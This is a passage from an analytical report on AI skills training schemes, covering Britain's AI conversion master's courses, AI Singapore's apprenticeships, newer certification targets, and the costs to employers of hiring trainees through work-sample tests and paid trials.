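If half the dropouts find AI jobs, only 15 of the 160 graduates placed in AI jobs would not have got one anyway. At $8,000 a place, the course costs $2.4 million, which is $15,000 for each graduate placed but $160,000 for each of those 15.

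Even this comparison may overstate the course's effect. If the course rejected the weaker applicants, more than 65% of those it admitted would have found jobs without it. Random assignment avoids this problem, so a 15% gain at Per Scholas is more convincing than an 80% placement rate.

### Britain's conversion courses

A conversion course is a master's degree for people whose first degree was in another subject. From 2020 the British government paid English universities to set up such courses in AI and data science, and funded scholarships for women, Black students, disabled students and other under-represented groups. The first phase cost £13.5 million, including £10 million for scholarships of £10,000 each, according to the final evaluation by Mellors-Bourne (2024). FE News' *OfS confirms £8.1 million boost for postgraduate AI conversion courses* reports a cost of £8.1 million for up to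 818 scholarships in the second phase, about as many as were awarded in one of that phase's two years.

CRAC's *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026), an evaluation by a careers research charity, counts at least 16,314 enrolments in the courses' two phases, well above the target of 10,900. Universities awarded 2,530 scholarships. Only 34% of students who started in 2023–24 lived in Britain before the course, so the enrolment figures overstate how many British specialists the programme added.

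Because these are master's degrees, they retrain graduates and do little for anyone without a first degree. They do widen the range of graduates. Among British students who started in 2023–24, 71% had a first degree in a subject that CRAC considers unrelated or only distantly related to AI, compared with 37% on similar courses outside the programme. (CRAC's unrelated subjects include economics and its distant ones include psychology, although both usually involve statistics.)

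The scholarships changed who enrolled. Women made up 66% of students with a scholarship, 36% of those without one, and 33% of students on similar courses outside the programme. In the first phase, half the British scholarship holders who answered a survey said they would not have enrolled without the money.

Most students seem to finish. Mellors-Bourne had records for about 1,100 early students, of whom 78% had completed within 14 months. Only 45 had withdrawn and another 45 had failed. Many of the rest were late with a project or retaking an assessment. Mellors-Bourne expected about 90% to finish within two years.

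The evidence on jobs is much thinner, because it comes from small surveys of people who chose to reply.

| Situation after the course | First phase (265 replies) | Second phase (239 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| New job or job offer | 45% | 29% |
| Started a doctorate | 8% | 12% |
| Stayed in previous job | 8% | 13% |
| Still looking | 36% | 46% |

CRAC describes the second set of results as positive for many students, partly because 54% had a job or a doctorate. But that figure includes people who kept the job they already had. In the second phase, 48 respondents, a fifth of the sample, had a new job or offer at an organisation that specialised in or used AI or data. Some of the 48 may not be building AI. Only 16 respondents said their new employer had required the qualification.

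The fall from 45% to 29% fits the weaker market for beginners, though the two groups of respondents may differ in other ways. In the second phase, 53% of British graduates found a new job or started a doctorate, compared with 32% of foreign graduates. Foreign graduates may face visa problems as well as doubts about their skills.

These results cannot show how much the courses helped. CRAC compared the students' backgrounds with those of students on other AI courses, but it did not compare their later jobs. In both phases, more than half the students surveyed had been in long-term jobs before the course, and some of them might have moved into data work even without a master's degree.

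Government money for the scholarships ended with the 2024–25 academic year, and most universities expect to fund few or none themselves. According to the last reports to the regulator, employers paid for only 12 scholarships, less than half the number expected a year earlier. Firms that badly needed more specialists could have paid for many more scholarships, though each firm would have risked losing the graduates to another employer.

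### AI Singapore's apprenticeships

AI Singapore, a national research and training programme, started its apprenticeships because it could not find enough Singaporean specialists for its own projects. After short, intensive training, apprentices build an AI system for a company, supervised by full-time engineers. The programme lasts six or nine months and pays apprentices S$4,000 a month, according to *Information Session 2*, an advertisement from the National University of Singapore. The stipend alone therefore costs the programme and its sponsors S$24,000 or S$36,000 for each apprentice. Apprentices pay S$817.50 towards administration, according to AI Singapore's *What are the financial and contractual obligations of AIAP?*

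Applicants do not formally need a degree. AI Singapore's *What type of candidates are we looking for in AIAP?* invites citizens with a degree, a diploma or a Nitec (a vocational certificate). But they must already be able to program, build machine-learning models and run them on rented cloud computers, and they must pass a technical assessment and an interview. An earlier article, GovTech's *Can’t find local AI talent?*, described the programme as one for new university graduates.

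A self-taught applicant could meet these requirements, but only after a lot of unpaid preparation. AI Singapore's *What It Takes To Be an AI Apprentice* calls the programme "deep-skilling rather than re-skilling" and recommends a reading guide designed to take up to 12 months. The apprenticeship is paid, but someone who works full-time and looks after children would struggle to complete the reading.

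The programme is also small. Singapore's digital development ministry told parliament in February that the programme had trained over 400 people since 2018, or roughly 50 a year (MDDI, 2026). More than 85% took AI engineering-related jobs elsewhere in the economy, and the rest joined AI Singapore.

Taken literally, the ministry's answer means that every graduate found AI work, but it includes no figure for dropouts. A member of parliament asked what share of each year's graduates AI Singapore had hired, and whether the advertised placement rate of over 90% reflected demand from other employers. The ministry referred him to its answer from the previous day, which has no yearly figures. Filling jobs at AI Singapore was one purpose of the programme, but those jobs are weaker evidence that private employers want its graduates.

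The apprentices could probably have found good jobs without the programme, since they could already build and run AI models when they started. In 2025, 75% of the National University of Singapore's data science graduates found full-time work, according to SUTD's *AI reshaping and creating Singapore jobs, but lack of experience a hurdle*. That figure covers full-time jobs of any kind, and the apprentices are a more select group, so the difference between 75% and 85% is weak evidence of the training's value. When more applicants pass the assessment than the programme can take, AI Singapore could measure that value by choosing among them at random.

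### Places promised in 2025 and 2026

Newer schemes have mostly published targets. EDB's *Singapore doubles down on AI with 800 new training spaces* (2025) announced 400 places at AI Singapore over three years, more than twice its past rate, and another 400 at companies including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Singapore Institute of Technology's *Become an Industry-Ready AI Practitioner in 6 Months* describes a scheme for new graduates and people in mid-career, with two months of classes and four months of company projects. In Britain, NICD's *Building Data Talent for the Future* quotes enthusiastic participants in a government-funded AI traineeship at a national data centre in Newcastle, but their enthusiasm doesn't show whether the traineeship led to jobs.

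OpenAI has set the largest target. In September 2025 it announced a plan to certify 10 million Americans by 2030, at levels ranging from basic use of AI at work to prompt engineering. That is nearly 20 times CSET's estimate of how many people build AI in the United States, so most of the certificates must be for people who use it. The target is for the number of certificates awarded and doesn't measure how many recipients get jobs.

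A certificate issued on that scale could teach people useful skills but do little for their job prospects, because employers can't use it to tell applicants apart if most of them have one. In the British and American hiring experiment, recruiters showed no clear preference for applicants with certificates over those who claimed AI skills without proof.

England's machine-learning apprenticeship avoids this problem because an apprentice is an employee from the first day. But the employer must choose the apprentice before the training starts. If the employer considers only people with strong mathematics and some programming, the apprenticeship will admit much the same people as a degree course.

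### What employers have to change

A course cannot help people get AI jobs if employers don't read their applications. To hire people who trained by other routes, an employer has to judge ability by something other than a degree, such as a work-sample test, in which applicants do a small piece of the job. A bank might give applicants three hours to work out why a fraud model has started to miss thefts, using a set of old card payments. It could let them use AI tools, as they would at work, and have them explain their choices in person.

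The staff time needed depends on who runs the test. Suppose 40 people without degrees finish a course, 16 of them could do the bank's job, and the bank wants to hire five. As in the earlier example with 500 applicants, an interview takes three hours, and the test passes 80% of the capable people and 20% of the rest, so about 73% of those who pass are capable. Supervising the test takes three hours and marking it takes half an hour per person, so testing all 40 takes 23 hours.

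| How the bank finds five capable people | Interviews | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews applicants with the degree, half of whom are capable | 10 | 30 |
| Interviews people from the course without a test | 12 or 13 | about 38 |
| Runs the test itself, then interviews | 7 | about 44 |
| Interviews people who passed a test run by the course | 7 | about 21 |

The bank has no reason to run the test alone when it can find enough graduates. The test becomes the cheapest option if the course runs it once and many employers use the results. But employers would have to trust those results, and a course provider that advertises its placement rate may be tempted to pass people too easily. An examiner whose income does not depend on the provider would be more credible.

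A paid trial provides better evidence than a three-hour test. In Year Up's internship, a firm sees someone's work for six months before deciding whether to offer a permanent job. Employers pay Year Up $16,700 for each intern, which covers 59% of the programme's cost. A three-month trial at an annual salary of £60,000 would cost the bank £15,000. If the bank keeps half the people it tries, then for each person it keeps, it also pays £15,000 in wages to someone who leaves, less the value of the work that person did. A trial is also risky for the worker, who may have to give up a secure job to take it.

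Trials and placements take up experienced engineers' time, which is probably what a firm short of specialists can least spare. About a third of students in the first phase of the British conversion courses had an industry placement, and more wanted one. In the second phase, 53% of respondents were dissatisfied with their opportunities to meet employers.

Employers may also be reluctant to train workers because rivals can hire them away. If a bank spends £20,000 teaching someone to build fraud models, a competitor that spent nothing can offer that person a higher salary. Katz and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, firms provide too little training in widely useful skills. Several banks could share the cost of a course, or a government could pay part of it, as Britain and Singapore have done.

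The bank also needs a junior job for the trainee to move into. If all its vacancies require five years' experience, a trainee who has passed the test and completed a trial still does not qualify. The bank would have to split a senior job, giving the trainee the data checks and routine monitoring and leaving the design of the system to an experienced engineer.
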